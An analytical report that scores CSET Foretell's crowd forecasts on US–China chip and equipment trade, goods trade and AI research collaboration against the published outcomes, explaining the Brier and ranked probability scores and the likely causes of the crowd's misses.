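# CSET Foretell's US–China AI and semiconductor forecasts scored against the resolved values

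## What Foretell asked and how its forecasts can be scored

Foretell was a public forecasting website that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, ran from 2020 to January 2022. Registered volunteers answered questions about technology and security with probabilities, which the site pooled into a single crowd forecast for each question. Many of the questions concerned the rivalry between the United States and China, such as how many dollars' worth of chips China would import or what share of a class of US visas would go to Chinese nationals. A read-only archive still shows the forecasts alongside the outcomes, so anyone can score them.

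### The platform and its forecasters

Cultivate Labs, a forecasting software company, built the site and helped CSET recruit forecasters. CSET's launch post, *Introducing Foretell* (2020), is dated 8 June, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative's season table lists 24 February as the start of the first scoring season. By October about 1,000 people had registered, most of them graduate students in relevant fields, according to *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), CSET's paper on its method. *The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020) counted only slightly more than 500 people with an accuracy score on the first 20 scored questions, and noted that the best of them were not experts in the subjects they forecast.

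The crowd changed in April 2021, when the platform started paying 50 "Pro Forecasters" monthly. Most had scored well on at least ten questions in the first season. A few came from the top ranks of two other forecasting sites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open (Pineda, 2021, *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02*). The crowd forecasting a question that closed in March 2021 therefore differed somewhat from the crowd forecasting one that closed that autumn.

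CSET then handed Foretell over to a larger project, INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). Russell (2022) announced the move to forecasters on 31 January 2022 in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*. A University of Maryland laboratory ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, on a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). The research organisation RAND partnered with Cultivate Labs in February 2024 to rebrand INFER, and in September 2024 it launched the successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). The initiative has since closed. Its archive covers all three programmes, with a combined 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions, of which 298 have scores.

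### From scenarios to questions

CSET tried to shed light on large policy questions by asking clusters of small questions with definite answers. Nobody can score an answer to whether the United States and China are entering a cold war. A forecast of next year's trade can be scored, but few policymakers care about it for its own sake, so CSET chose small questions that together bear on a large one. This approach is a simplified version of a proposal by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-founded the Good Judgment Project.

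CSET defines a scenario as a picture of some part of the world three to seven years ahead. A predictor is a trend that would point towards the scenario, such as rising US–China tensions, and a metric is a measure of the predictor over the next three to 18 months. Page and colleagues used four metrics for tensions: goods trade between the two countries, the Chinese share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability), unfavourable views of China in a Pew survey of Americans, and Japanese air force sorties against Chinese aircraft. They then averaged the crowd's trend departures, meaning how far it expected each metric to differ from a mechanical extension of its past values.

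CSET counted every Foretell question as a metric, even one on the likelihood of military conflict in the South China Sea. This report uses the term more narrowly because that is more practical for scoring. Here, a metric question is about the future value of a published statistic, and an event question is about whether something will happen.

*Four Possible Scenarios*, published in December 2020 by the CSET researchers Saif M. Khan and Michael Page, is the fullest application to chips. It starts from two predictors: China's access to foreign chips and its access to foreign semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), the machines used to make chips. Access to each could stay open or narrow, which gives four scenarios.

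| | Access to foreign SME continues | Access to foreign SME shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to foreign chips continues** | I. China imports chips while building up its own industry | II. China stays dependent on imported chips |
| **Access to foreign chips shrinks** | III. China makes more of its own chips | IV. China loses access to advanced chips |

In world I, the United States and its allies do not tighten export controls, and China slowly reduces its reliance on foreign chips. Khan and Page cited a projection that China's share of global chipmaking capacity would rise from 15% in 2020 to 24% by 2030. World II has new controls on equipment alone. China's plans for advanced factories stall, and the United States and its allies can still cut off chips later. World III has new controls on chips alone. China subsidises its chipmakers to buy more foreign machines, and its capacity grows,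 much of it in older technology. World IV combines both sets of controls, and the global supply chain splits into one for China and one for everyone else.

Seven metrics were meant to show the direction of change. Three covered chips: China's total chip imports, US chip exports to China, and changes in chip export policy. Four covered semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME): China's total SME imports, US SME exports to China, Chinese customers' share of the five largest SME makers' revenue, and changes in SME export controls.

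These figures distinguish the four worlds only in combination. Large chip imports fit worlds I and II equally well, so the equipment figures are needed to tell them apart. The import total is also a crude measure of what Khan and Page cared about most, because it adds up the dollar value of every kind of chip. China could lose access to the most advanced chips while the total value of its chip imports reached a record. A crowd could forecast the metric well and be wrong about the scenario, or the reverse. The scores below cover only forecasts of the metric.

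### From an archived question to a score

It is best to fix the list of questions before computing any scores, because someone who already knows the results can make the crowd look better or worse by choosing which questions to keep. The list includes every question about US–China technology rivalry that Foretell opened and settled. This excludes voided questions, which Foretell cancelled without a score, for example because the data were wrong or no longer published. It also excludes some conditional questions. Foretell asked about O visas for Chinese nationals in two versions, one conditional on Donald Trump winning the 2020 election and one on Joe Biden winning it, and only the Biden version could have an outcome because he won.

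The next step is to take the final crowd forecast for each question on the list, which is the last combined probability the platform computed before the question closed to forecasters. INFER's staff said the crowd forecast would start as the plain mean of individual forecasts and later give more weight to people with good track records. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) repeated this description two years later, still using the future tense for the weighting. The archive omits individual forecasts, so outsiders cannot recompute the crowd forecast or try another way of combining the individual ones.

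Each question named a data source in advance, and the platform's staff used it to determine the outcome. Under INFER, they reserved sole discretion over the answer. For questions with ranges of values, or bins, the archive marks the bin the outcome fell in.

The score itself is simple arithmetic. Let p₁ to pₖ be the crowd's probabilities for the k bins, and let o equal 1 for the bin that happened and 0 for every other bin. Then:

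Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₖ − oₖ)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and putting 100% on a wrong bin gives the worst possible score, 2. Equal probabilities on all k bins always score 1 − 1/k, which is 0.50 for two bins and 0.80 for five. For yes-or-no questions, some writers count only one of the two bins, which halves every score.

The Brier score ignores the order of bins that run from low to high, because it counts each bin separately, however near or far it is from the outcome. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, also points this out. Suppose there are five bins and the outcome falls in the top one. Two forecasters each gave that bin 8%, but one put the remaining 92% on the bin just below it and the other put it on the lowest bin. Both get a Brier score of 1.69, though the first forecast was much closer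 to the outcome.

The ranked probability score, or ranked score for short, repairs this by working with running totals. Let P₁ be the probability of the lowest bin, P₂ the probability of the lowest two together, and so on, and let O₁, O₂ and the rest be the same running totals for the outcome. Then:

Ranked score = ((P₁ − O₁)² + (P₂ − O₂)² + … + (Pₖ₋₁ − Oₖ₋₁)²) ÷ (k − 1)

The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). The forecaster who was off by one bin now scores 0.21, and the one who was off by four bins scores 0.85.

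When there are more than two options, the Brier score also depends on how a forecaster spreads probability among the options that did not happen. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) contains an example in which a forecaster who gave the true outcome 50% beats one who gave it 55%. With three options, a forecast of 50, 25 and 25% scores 0.375 if the first option happens, which is better than the 0.405 for a forecast of 55, 45 and 0%. The ranked score also depends on the probabilities given to bins that did not happen, but it does so to reflect their distance from the bin that did.

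The last step is to compare the score with a baseline, because a score of 0.6 or 0.9 means little on its own. The simplest is the uniform baseline, the score of a forecast that gives every bin the same probability. Pineda described that forecast as the starting point for someone who knows nothing, and *Who has the best probabilities?* treats it as the forecast to beat.

### What the platform's own scores measured

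The archive's leaderboards rank people by relative Brier score, which earlier versions of the site called Net Brier Points or the Accuracy Score. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the formula. For each day a person has a forecast in place, the software takes that person's Brier score and subtracts the median score of everyone with a forecast that day. It then adds up the differences and divides by the number of days the question was open. A negative score means the person did better than the median on average. In the paper's two-day example, two people each put 75% on an event that then happens. The person who forecast on the first day gets −0.5, and the person who waited until the second day gets −0.25.

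*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) notes that Foretell summed these results over questions, though it defines the relative score against the crowd's combined forecast instead of the median. For scale, the person who came fourth of 397 in the 2021 season had a total of −1.624, according to the forecasting group Samotsvety's *Team achievements* page.

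Relative scores are useful for comparing forecasters with each other, but not for judging the crowd, because they measure each forecaster against the crowd. Even if everybody had been badly wrong, somebody would still have ranked first. It is unclear whether Foretell ever used a version of the Brier score that accounts for the order of the bins. The formula in Schuler and colleagues uses the ordinary Brier score, which ignores order, and the questions-and-answers pages of 2022 and 2024 mention no other version. All the crowd scores given here are new calculations from the archive's percentages, not numbers the platform published.

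The leaderboard rule may also have affected the forecasts people entered. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Sempere and Lawsen proved that the Cultivate Labs rule is not proper. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't happen by then, the question runs for a year and resolves no. If the event happens, the question closes early and those two weeks count as full participation. If it doesn't, they are only a small part of the year. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by declaring about 74% at the start. Sempere and Lawsen also quote one of Foretell's top forecasters, who commented on a question about antitrust suits against big technology companies that a yes would bring many points, while a no would probably come only after five years, when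 the points would no longer matter.

This mainly affects event questions. A metric question with a fixed closing date does not reward exaggeration in this way, because the total for a calendar year cannot be known before the year ends.

A subtler worry is that forecasters can copy the crowd's forecast. A Cultivate Labs developer who posts as BenRoesch on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that copying gains them nothing, since not forecasting earns the same score. Sempere and Lawsen disagree, arguing that someone who knows nothing can still gain by submitting the crowd's average, because an average of many forecasts generally beats the typical individual forecast. They add that people who do this seldom return to update their forecasts, which slows the crowd's response to news.

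### Chinese chip imports in 2021

For example, one of Khan and Page's seven metrics was the value of China's semiconductor chip imports, as recorded in United Nations trade data under a single customs code. The question, archived by the RAND Forecasting Initiative as *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports* (2020), opened on 18 November 2020 and closed on 1 March 2021. The answer fell in the highest bin, more than $380 billion, to which the crowd had given a probability of 8%.

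| Imports in 2021 | Final crowd forecast | Squared gap (Brier) | Running total | Squared gap (ranked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $260 billion | 4% | 0.0016 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| $260–300 billion | 16% | 0.0256 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Over $300 billion, up to $340 billion | 46% | 0.2116 | 0.66 | 0.4356 |
| Over $340 billion, up to $380 billion | 27% | 0.0729 | 0.93 | 0.8649 |
| More than $380 billion (happened) | 8% | 0.8464 | – | – |

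The third column adds up to a Brier score of about 1.16, far worse than the uniform baseline of 0.80. The last column adds up to 1.342, and dividing by four gives a ranked score of about 0.34, against 0.30 for equal probabilities. (The percentages come to 101 because of rounding. Rescaling them to 100 moves the scores to 1.15 and 0.33.)

The crowd therefore scored 45% worse than equal probabilities on the unranked score and 12% worse on the ranked score. The gap is smaller on the ranked score because the crowd put 27% on the bin next to the right one and only 4% on the farthest bin, where equal probabilities put 20%. If imports had landed in the crowd's favourite bin, $300–340 billion, the crowd would have beaten equal probabilities, with 0.40 against 0.80 on the unranked score and 0.04 against 0.10 on the ranked score. The ranked score for equal probabilities depends on which bin is right,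 so it has to be calculated separately for each question.

One result isn't enough to show that this was a bad forecast, because outcomes with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. It takes many questions to tell bad judgement from bad luck. If the crowd's probabilities had been exactly right, its average Brier score over many questions like this one would have been about 0.69, comfortably better than the baseline.

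### Closing dates and baselines

The chip question closed at the end of February 2021, so the crowd was forecasting ten months of trade that had not yet taken place. The platform did not resolve the question until 21 December 2022. The archive records only 71 forecasts from 59 people, so at least 47 of them never updated their forecast.

Other Foretell questions stayed open until after the period they measured had ended. By then a forecaster may have had most of the monthly figures and needed to predict little of the total. A good final score on such a question shows that the crowd could read the data, which is useful but much less valuable than foresight. An average score across both kinds of question depends mostly on how many of each it includes. The leaderboards largely avoid this problem because they compare each person with others on the same day. A score for the crowd as a whole doesn't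 make that comparison, so it means little unless the closing date is given with it.

The uniform baseline's score partly reflects forecasting that the question writers did when they chose the bins. CSET's staff supplied forecasters with historical data and drew the bins with past values in view. On the chip question, putting 20% on each bin amounts to a 60% chance that imports would fall between $260 billion and $380 billion, a range that someone who knew nothing about the chip trade could not have named.

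Small changes to the bins also change the result. Merging the two lowest bins, neither of which contained the outcome, worsens the crowd's ranked score on the same forecast from 0.34 to 0.45, while the baseline's score improves slightly from 0.30 to 0.29. The crowd then loses by 0.16 instead of 0.04. For metric questions, a mechanical projection of the historical data is a more natural baseline than equal probabilities, and CSET made that comparison for the first 16 to resolve. Event questions usually have no such series to project, and equal probabilities can be very easy to beat on them. On a yes-or-no question about something that rarely happens, a forecast of 5% will nearly always score better than one of 50%.

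## Trade and semiconductor forecasts against the published figures

The twelve questions below are about goods trade between the United States and China, China's overall trade, or trade in chips and the machines that make them. Each question had five bins, so a forecast that gave every bin the same probability would have scored 0.80.

| Question | Closed | Forecasters | Favourite | Outcome | Brier score |
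|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China goods trade, 2020 | 28 Sep 2020 | 48 | $450–600bn (60%) | $450–600bn (60%) | 0.23 |
| China's trade-to-GDP ratio, first half of 2021 | 1 Feb 2021 | 52 | 0.30–0.35 (53%) | 0.35–0.40 (22%) | 0.93 |
| US–China goods trade, 2021* | 1 Mar 2021 | 69 | $480–560bn (36%) | Over $640bn (10%) | 1.05 |
| Chinese chip imports, 2021 | 1 Mar 2021 | 59 | $300–340bn (46%) | Over $380bn (8%) | 1.16 |
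| Chinese SME imports, 2021 | 1 Mar 2021 | 59 | $30–40bn (38%) | $40–50bn (13%) | 1.05 |
| US chip exports to China, first half of 2021 | 1 Mar 2021 | 62 | $4.5–5.1bn (34%) | Over $5.7bn (11%) | 1.02 |
| Share of top five SME makers' revenue from China, 2021 | 20 Apr 2021 | 63 | 25–30% (44%) | 25–30% (44%) | 0.43 |
| US–China goods trade, 2022 | 16 Nov 2021 | 62 | $525–650bn (56%) | $650–775bn (30%) | 0.81 |
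| Chinese chip imports, 2022 | 1 Jan 2023 | 70 | $380–410bn (40%) | Over $410bn (36%) | 0.61 |
| Chinese SME imports, 2022 | 1 Jan 2023 | 63 | $35–45bn (53%) | $35–45bn (53%) | 0.31 |
| US chip exports to China, 2022 | 1 Jan 2023 | 72 | $8.5–10bn (71%) | $8.5–10bn (71%) | 0.12 |
| US SME exports to China, 2022* | 1 Jan 2023 | 82 | $6–7bn (51%) | $5–6bn (30%) | 0.77 |

(The percentages in the two rows with an asterisk come from older copies of the platform's pages, which may combine individual forecasts differently from the archive.)

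The twelve scores average 0.71, slightly better than equal probabilities would score. The five questions about 2021 that closed by 1 March of that year average 1.04, while the four that stayed open until 1 January 2023 average 0.45.

### The misses of early 2021

On all five early questions, the outcome fell in a higher bin than the one the crowd thought most likely, and on three of them it fell in the top bin. The crowd does better under the ranked score, which gives credit for near misses, but assigning equal probability to every bin still scores better than the crowd on four of the five questions and about as well on the trade-to-GDP ratio.

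The crowd's mean forecasts, which the platform published when it reissued the questions for 2022, were too low in all three cases. The RAND Forecasting Initiative gives a mean of $325 billion for Chinese chip imports in 2021, but the actual figure was over $380 billion, at least 17% higher. It gives a mean of $33 billion for SME imports, against an outcome of $40–50 billion. For US–China goods trade, the Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2021) gives a mean of $524 billion. The US Census Bureau's total was $657.4 billion, about 25% higher.

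The semiconductor figures depend on which customs codes are counted. Foretell took its data from the United Nations trade database and defined chips as everything under code 8542, which covers integrated circuits, so the total excludes chips that enter China inside finished phones. For semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists five codes: 8486, 903082, 903141, 854311 and 901041. The SME totals also include some machines for making solar panels and flat displays, because 8486, the broadest code, covers them.

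The crowd's forecasts were too low on all five questions, but the misses are better read as one large surprise than as five separate errors. The crowd's probabilities for an outcome at least as high as the real one ranged from 8% for chip imports to 25% for the trade-to-GDP ratio. If the five questions had been independent, the chance of all five outcomes being so high would have been about 1 in 25,000. But they were far from independent. When Americans buy more laptops and phones, US–China trade goes up, and so do the chip imports of the Chinese factories that assemble them. If the questions had been perfectly correlated, the chance would have been 8%.

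### What pushed trade up in 2021

The best-documented cause is pandemic demand. *Electronic Products*, part of the US International Trade Commission's annual review of American trade, attributes much of the growth in 2021 to people buying computers for remote work and school. US imports of electronic products from China rose by $22.4 billion that year, or 13.9%. Worldwide chip sales rose by 26.2%.

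US exports of semiconductors to all countries rose by 18.4% in 2021. USITC attributes the increase to both higher unit values and higher production volumes, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Chinese importers presumably faced the same rising prices during the chip shortage, but how much of the increase in their import bill came from price rather than quantity is unknown.

Prices also help explain the miss on China's trade-to-GDP ratio. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the trade-to-GDP ratio for China be* (2020), CSET wanted this metric to show whether China was becoming more isolated. The calculation divided trade in dollars, unadjusted for inflation, by GDP at constant 2015 prices, so higher prices would have raised the ratio even if China had traded the same quantities.

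The industry association SEMI (2022) reported that worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment rose by 44% to a record $102.6 billion. Chinese orders from foreign suppliers rose by 58%, making China the largest market for the second year in a row, according to SEMI data in The Japan Times (2022). USITC's *Machinery* reports that US exports of this equipment to all countries grew by 29%.

Stockpiling is a third cause, and the only one that came directly from the rivalry between the two countries. According to USITC, US chip exports to China rose partly because firms such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC built up stocks against American sanctions. (USITC dates those sanctions to September 2021, but it probably means September 2020, when the US restricted exports to SMIC, because the news reports it cites for the stockpiling appeared in February and April 2021.) Nobody has put a dollar figure on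 this effect, but it means that export controls, or the fear of them, raised trade in the short run.

### Why the crowd did not see it coming

Forecasters could not have known how long the boom would last, but some evidence of it was available before the questions closed. A Bloomberg News report from the start of February 2021, cited by USITC, described China stockpiling chips and chipmaking machines. Trade had also recovered strongly in late 2020, and China had again become the top US trading partner that year, according to USITC's *U.S. Trade by Industry Sectors and Selected Trading Partners*.

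Old data probably explains a good part of the error. When CSET opened the question on 2021 trade in September 2020, the background text gave a total of $332 billion for the first eight months of 2020 and an annual pace of $498 billion (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *What will total U.S. trade volume with China*, 2020). Trade then rose from an average of $41.5 billion a month to about $57 billion a month from September to December, which brought the 2020 total to $560.1 billion. The platform settled the 2020 question on 5 February 2021, more than three weeks before the 2021 question closed, but the crowd's mean forecast for 2021 was still $36 billion below the 2020 total. At least 41 of the 69 forecasters never revised their first forecast.

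The same problem is more pronounced in the chip question. Chinese chip imports came to about $350 billion in 2020, nearly 15% more than in 2019, and that figure was circulating by the first days of March 2021, just as the question closed. The crowd's mean forecast of $325 billion implied a 7% fall from 2020 but modest growth from the 2019 total of roughly $305 billion. The RAND Forecasting Initiative notes that the crowd made this forecast before data for 2020 were available, so forecasters were probably extrapolating from data that ended in 2019.

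On ten of the twelve questions, the crowd's favourite was the middle of the five bins. Question writers tend to put the middle bin where they expect the answer, so this need not be a mistake, but it suggests that the crowd added little to what CSET's staff had assumed when they drew the bins. If the staff worked from old data, the crowd's forecasts repeated the error.

Another possible explanation is that forecasters expected the two economies to decouple and the totals to be lower as a result. This is conjecture, because the archive has no individual forecasts or comments. The question backgrounds could have suggested the idea, since those for the trade questions described an escalating trade war and those for the semiconductor questions discussed export controls at length. But the forecasts support it only weakly. On chip imports, the crowd gave 35% to the two bins above the middle one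 and 20% to the two below. On 2021 trade, US chip exports and the trade-to-GDP ratio, it split the probability outside the middle bin almost evenly between higher and lower values. It leaned clearly low only on Chinese SME imports, with 44% below the middle bin and 18% above. Controls also looked most likely to affect that question, since the US had just restricted exports to SMIC and was considering more restrictions. An expectation of decoupling may have lowered that forecast, but stale data is the simpler explanation for the other four.

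The question on equipment makers' revenue fits this reading. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) concerned China's share of sales at Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron and ASML. The crowd gave 44% to the correct bin, again the middle one, and put most of the rest on higher bins. People who expected a rapid decoupling should have favored the lower bins. The question was easier in one respect, because a worldwide boom raises both Chinese and total sales, so much of its effect on China's share cancels out. If Chinese purchases grew by 58% and world sales by 44%, China's share would have risen by only about a tenth, for example from 26% to 28.5%. The crowd's success here is therefore weak evidence that it understood the boom.

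### What the site showed at the time

Copies of the site's public figures from early 2021 show a slightly less confident crowd than the archive does. One copy, from when the chip-import question had 70 of its eventual 71 forecasts, puts 38% on the crowd's favourite bin and 12% on the bin that proved correct. The archive has 46% and 8%. One more forecast could not have moved a plain average of 59 people that far, so the archive must combine the forecasts in some other way, even for questions that closed in the platform's first season.

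On the percentages from early 2021, the crowd scores 1.03 for chip imports, 0.94 for SME imports and 0.92 for US chip exports, each about 0.1 better than on the archive's percentages. The crowd's favoured bins also change. In the earlier copy, it leans towards $5.1–5.7 billion for US chip exports, one bin below the correct one, and gives nearly equal probability to $20–30 billion and $30–40 billion for SME imports. All three forecasts still score worse than equal probabilities would, so the method of combining forecasts made the misses worse but did not cause them.

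### Why the 2022 questions look better

CSET opened the four semiconductor questions about 2022 on 20 April 2021, and they stayed open until 1 January 2023, by which time most of the monthly figures for 2022 were out. Forecasters also made repeat forecasts far more often. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 620 forecasts from 70 people on Chinese chip imports in 2022, about nine each, compared with 1.2 each on the 2021 version.

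The best score in the table, 0.12 for US chip exports to China, is therefore not strong evidence of foresight. The crowd ended with 71% on the correct bin, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021) shows. The same forecast would have been impressive in spring 2021, when CSET's middle bin was $10–11.5 billion, one bin above the correct one.

The crowd's final forecast for Chinese chip imports was split almost evenly between $380–410 billion and the top bin, which was correct. Its ranked score was a respectable 0.12, better than the 0.30 for equal probabilities. Still, the 36% it gave the correct bin seems surprisingly low with so little of the year left to forecast.

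US–China goods trade in 2022 is a better test because that question closed on 16 November 2021, before the year had begun. The crowd's forecast was again too low. It gave its highest probability, 56%, to $525–650 billion, and the outcome was one bin higher. Trade in 2021 ended at $657.4 billion, so it would have had to fall in 2022 to land in that range. Trade was still growing when the question closed. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *January 2022 Trade Bulletin* (2022) reports that US imports from China reached $48.4 billion in November 2021, their highest monthly level since October 2018. Forecasters could not have seen that figure before the question closed.

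In mid-March 2021, when only five people had forecast, the site showed 31% for the bin that turned out to be correct. Eight months and more than 250 forecasts later, it showed 30%. The probability of the two lowest bins had fallen from 23% to 12%, with the difference going to the middle bin. Some of this shift may come from the different ways of combining forecasts. Apart from that, the crowd thought a collapse in trade less likely than before but still expected the pandemic boom to fade. The Brier score of 0.81 is marginally worse than equal probabilities would have scored, but the ranked score of 0.12 is better than the baseline's 0.15 because the crowd missed by only one bin.

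### Equipment exports and the October 2022 controls

US exports of chipmaking equipment to China are the only case in the table where the outcome fell below the range the crowd thought most likely. The total for 2022 was $5.87 billion, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, while the crowd had put 51% on $6–7 billion and 30% on the correct range. Another $134 million of exports would have brought the total to $6 billion.

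The most obvious possible cause of the shortfall is the export controls that the US Commerce Department issued on 7 October 2022. The *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* summarises them as covering supercomputers, advanced computing, the most advanced chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. Most equipment remained exportable, including machines for making older types of chip. The rules could affect exports for less than a quarter of the year, but a small effect would have been enough to change the result. At $6 billion a year, exports average $1.5 billion a quarter, so a 9% drop in the final quarter would account for the whole shortfall.

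Equipment makers also faced weakening chip demand in the second half of 2022. *Semiconductor forecast and Capital Spending for 2022 and 2023 lowered*, a market update by Vaux from the research firm TechInsights, attributes this to inflation, tighter monetary policy, lockdowns in China and the war in Ukraine. The update's September 2022 edition cut the forecast for chipmakers' capital spending, which pays for these machines, before the controls came out. The annual export total cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of weaker demand. Comparing monthly exports of the restricted and unrestricted types of machine would be a much better test. The controls may plausibly have tipped the total below $6 billion, but this evidence does not establish that they did.

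The export figure also misses some American equipment. The *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* concludes from gaps between China's import records and other countries' export records that part of China's supply probably arrives through Singapore and Hong Kong. A machine that an American company ships by that route may not be recorded as a US export to China.

Foretell had asked about the same exports for the first half of 2021, but CSET voided that question and reissued it for 2022. The notice on the RAND Forecasting Initiative page gives the reason only as "a data error". In June 2021 the platform warned forecasters on the new question that the UN's export figures already include re-exports (foreign goods that pass through the United States), so adding the two would count some machines twice. A similar mistake may have led CSET to void the first version, though nothing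 on the page confirms it. If the question had stood, the crowd might have missed for a sixth time. Shortly before the voided question closed, the site showed a favourite of $2.7–3.2 billion, again the middle bin, in a year when US equipment exports to the world grew by 29%.

### Totals and shares after 2021

CSET intended the forecasts of US exports and Chinese imports to be read together, to show how much of China's supply comes from the United States. US chip exports to China exceeded $5.7 billion in the first half of 2021. They were at most $10 billion in all of 2022, an average of at least 12% less per half-year. China imported over $410 billion of chips from all countries in 2022, so direct US exports made up no more than 2.4% of the total. Chips that American firms design but have made in Taiwan count as Taiwanese. The American share was larger for equipment, between 13% and 17%. China's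 total chip imports showed no sign of decoupling in 2022. The fall in direct US chip sales may have been one, but the end of stockpiling and the weaker market would have had the same effect.

The platform's chip-import series ends with that 2022 figure. The *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* has 2023 equipment data from eleven suppliers, the largest being Japan at about $11.1 billion. Averaging China's import records and the suppliers' export records gives a total of roughly $41 billion. The analysis may define equipment differently from Foretell, but its figure is within the 2022 range of $35–45 billion. A full year of American controls had therefore not visibly cut the value of China's equipment imports.

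## Forecasts on AI research, visas and government decisions

The crowd forecast less trade between the United States and China than occurred. Its errors on research, visas and public opinion were mostly in the opposite direction, with fewer joint papers, fewer visas for Chinese nationals and more American hostility to China than it forecast. It scored best on questions about whether a government would take some dramatic step by a deadline, all of which resolved to no.

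### What the research questions measured

Foretell apparently never asked for China's share of all AI papers, a common way to compare countries. It did ask how many AI papers would appear on the preprint site arXiv, as one forecaster's history in the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive shows, but that count was worldwide. INFER's *New question release* (2022) cited a rise in China's share of research papers from 4.26% in 1997 to 27.68% in 2017, but its question was whether a Chinese institution would publish the most AI papers ranked in the top 10%.

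Foretell measured how closely American and Chinese researchers work together by the percentage of American AI papers with a co-author in China, and whether China is catching up by the ratio of Chinese to American papers among the most cited 1%. INFER added the questions about leading institutions and countries in 2022, after dividing AI competition into research, human capital and technology in *Who is winning the AI race* (2022). A later and smaller crowd answered these questions, with 31 to 33 people forecasting on the two scored here.

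### Joint papers

The co-author question for 2021 closed on 1 April of that year with 106 forecasters. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020), the crowd gave a 44% probability to 17–19% and 21% to the correct range, 15–17%. Its Brier score was 0.89 and its ranked score 0.17, both worse than the 0.80 and 0.15 that equal probabilities would have scored. The crowd's median was 18.4%, at least 1.4 percentage points too high because the correct range ended at 17%.

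CSET may have encouraged the error by telling forecasters in its background text that the decoupling visible in economic and immigration data did not yet appear to affect research. The crowd's forecast still moved in the right direction before the question closed, as a copy of the site from early 2021 shows it leaning towards 19–21%.

The score also depends on a narrow margin, because the crowd would have scored 0.43 if the figure had come out just above 17%. Staff settled the question on 3 January 2022, when databases were probably still adding papers from the previous year. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's version of the question for 2022, updates from the data vendor can change past values.

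The percentage can fall without a drop in joint papers if Americans publish more papers without Chinese co-authors. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) still described the two countries as the world's leading collaborators in AI research.

### Highly cited papers

The crowd did much better on citations. For 2021, there were 92 Chinese papers in the top 1% for every 100 American ones, a ratio of 0.92, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the ratio of China-authored to U.S.-authored highly cited (top 1%)* (2021). The crowd's median forecast was just under 0.9. It gave a 27% probability to the range from 0.8 to 0.9, 22% to the correct range from 0.9 to 1, and 26% to China matching or passing the United States.

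The crowd scored 0.72 on this question, better than the 0.93 that equal probabilities across its 15 bins would have scored. The crowd's ranked score was 0.03, against 0.09 for equal probabilities. The question closed on 4 December 2021, when the year was nearly over. The ratio had also been climbing fairly steadily for a decade, which made it easier to forecast than trade during the pandemic. CSET found that China's output of AI papers in the top 5% rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019.

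INFER's forecasters gave a 73% chance that a Chinese institution would have the most "high impact" AI papers in 2022, and one did, for a Brier score of 0.15. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will a Chinese institution have the most "high impact" AI* (2022) defines high impact as a field-weighted citation score above 1.5, which means over 50% more citations than the average for comparable papers. On *Which country will have published the second most "high impact" journal articles* (2022), the forecasters gave 76% to the European Union, which was correct, for a score of 0.10. They gave China only 2%, presumably because almost everyone expected it to come first. Both questions stayed open until the end of 2022, and the previous year's ranking probably made the answers easy to predict.

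### How the counting rules shape the figures

CSET's data came from large databases of papers on every subject, so it used a model to pick out the AI papers. CSET trained the model on papers from arXiv, where the categories include artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language, multi-agent systems and robotics, and used it to predict which papers from elsewhere would belong in those categories. Foretell's definition of "AI" therefore roughly matched that of arXiv's users, which probably covers computing research better than, for example, uses of AI in medicine.

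*Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) uses CSET's more recent counts, which also rely on models trained on arXiv. Those models work on English text, and the counts miss many Chinese journals. The missing journals would badly distort China's share of all papers, but they should matter less for papers written with Americans, most of which are presumably in English.

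Under Foretell's rule, a paper counts in full for both the United States and China if it has at least one author at an institution in each country. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses fractional counting, so a paper with four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France counts as four sixths American and one sixth Chinese. Foretell would have counted the same paper as a whole paper for both countries and as a US–China collaboration.

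Counting joint papers for both countries pulls the citation ratio towards 1. It cannot put the trailing country ahead, and the effect is small when the countries are nearly level. CSET found that joint papers made up 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019. Suppose the United States has 100 top papers and China has 92, with 24 papers counted in both totals. Removing those 24 leaves 76 and 68, which lowers the ratio from 0.92 to 0.89. If China had only 50 top papers, removing the same 24 would lower the ratio from 0.50 to 0.34.

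### Research questions without an outcome

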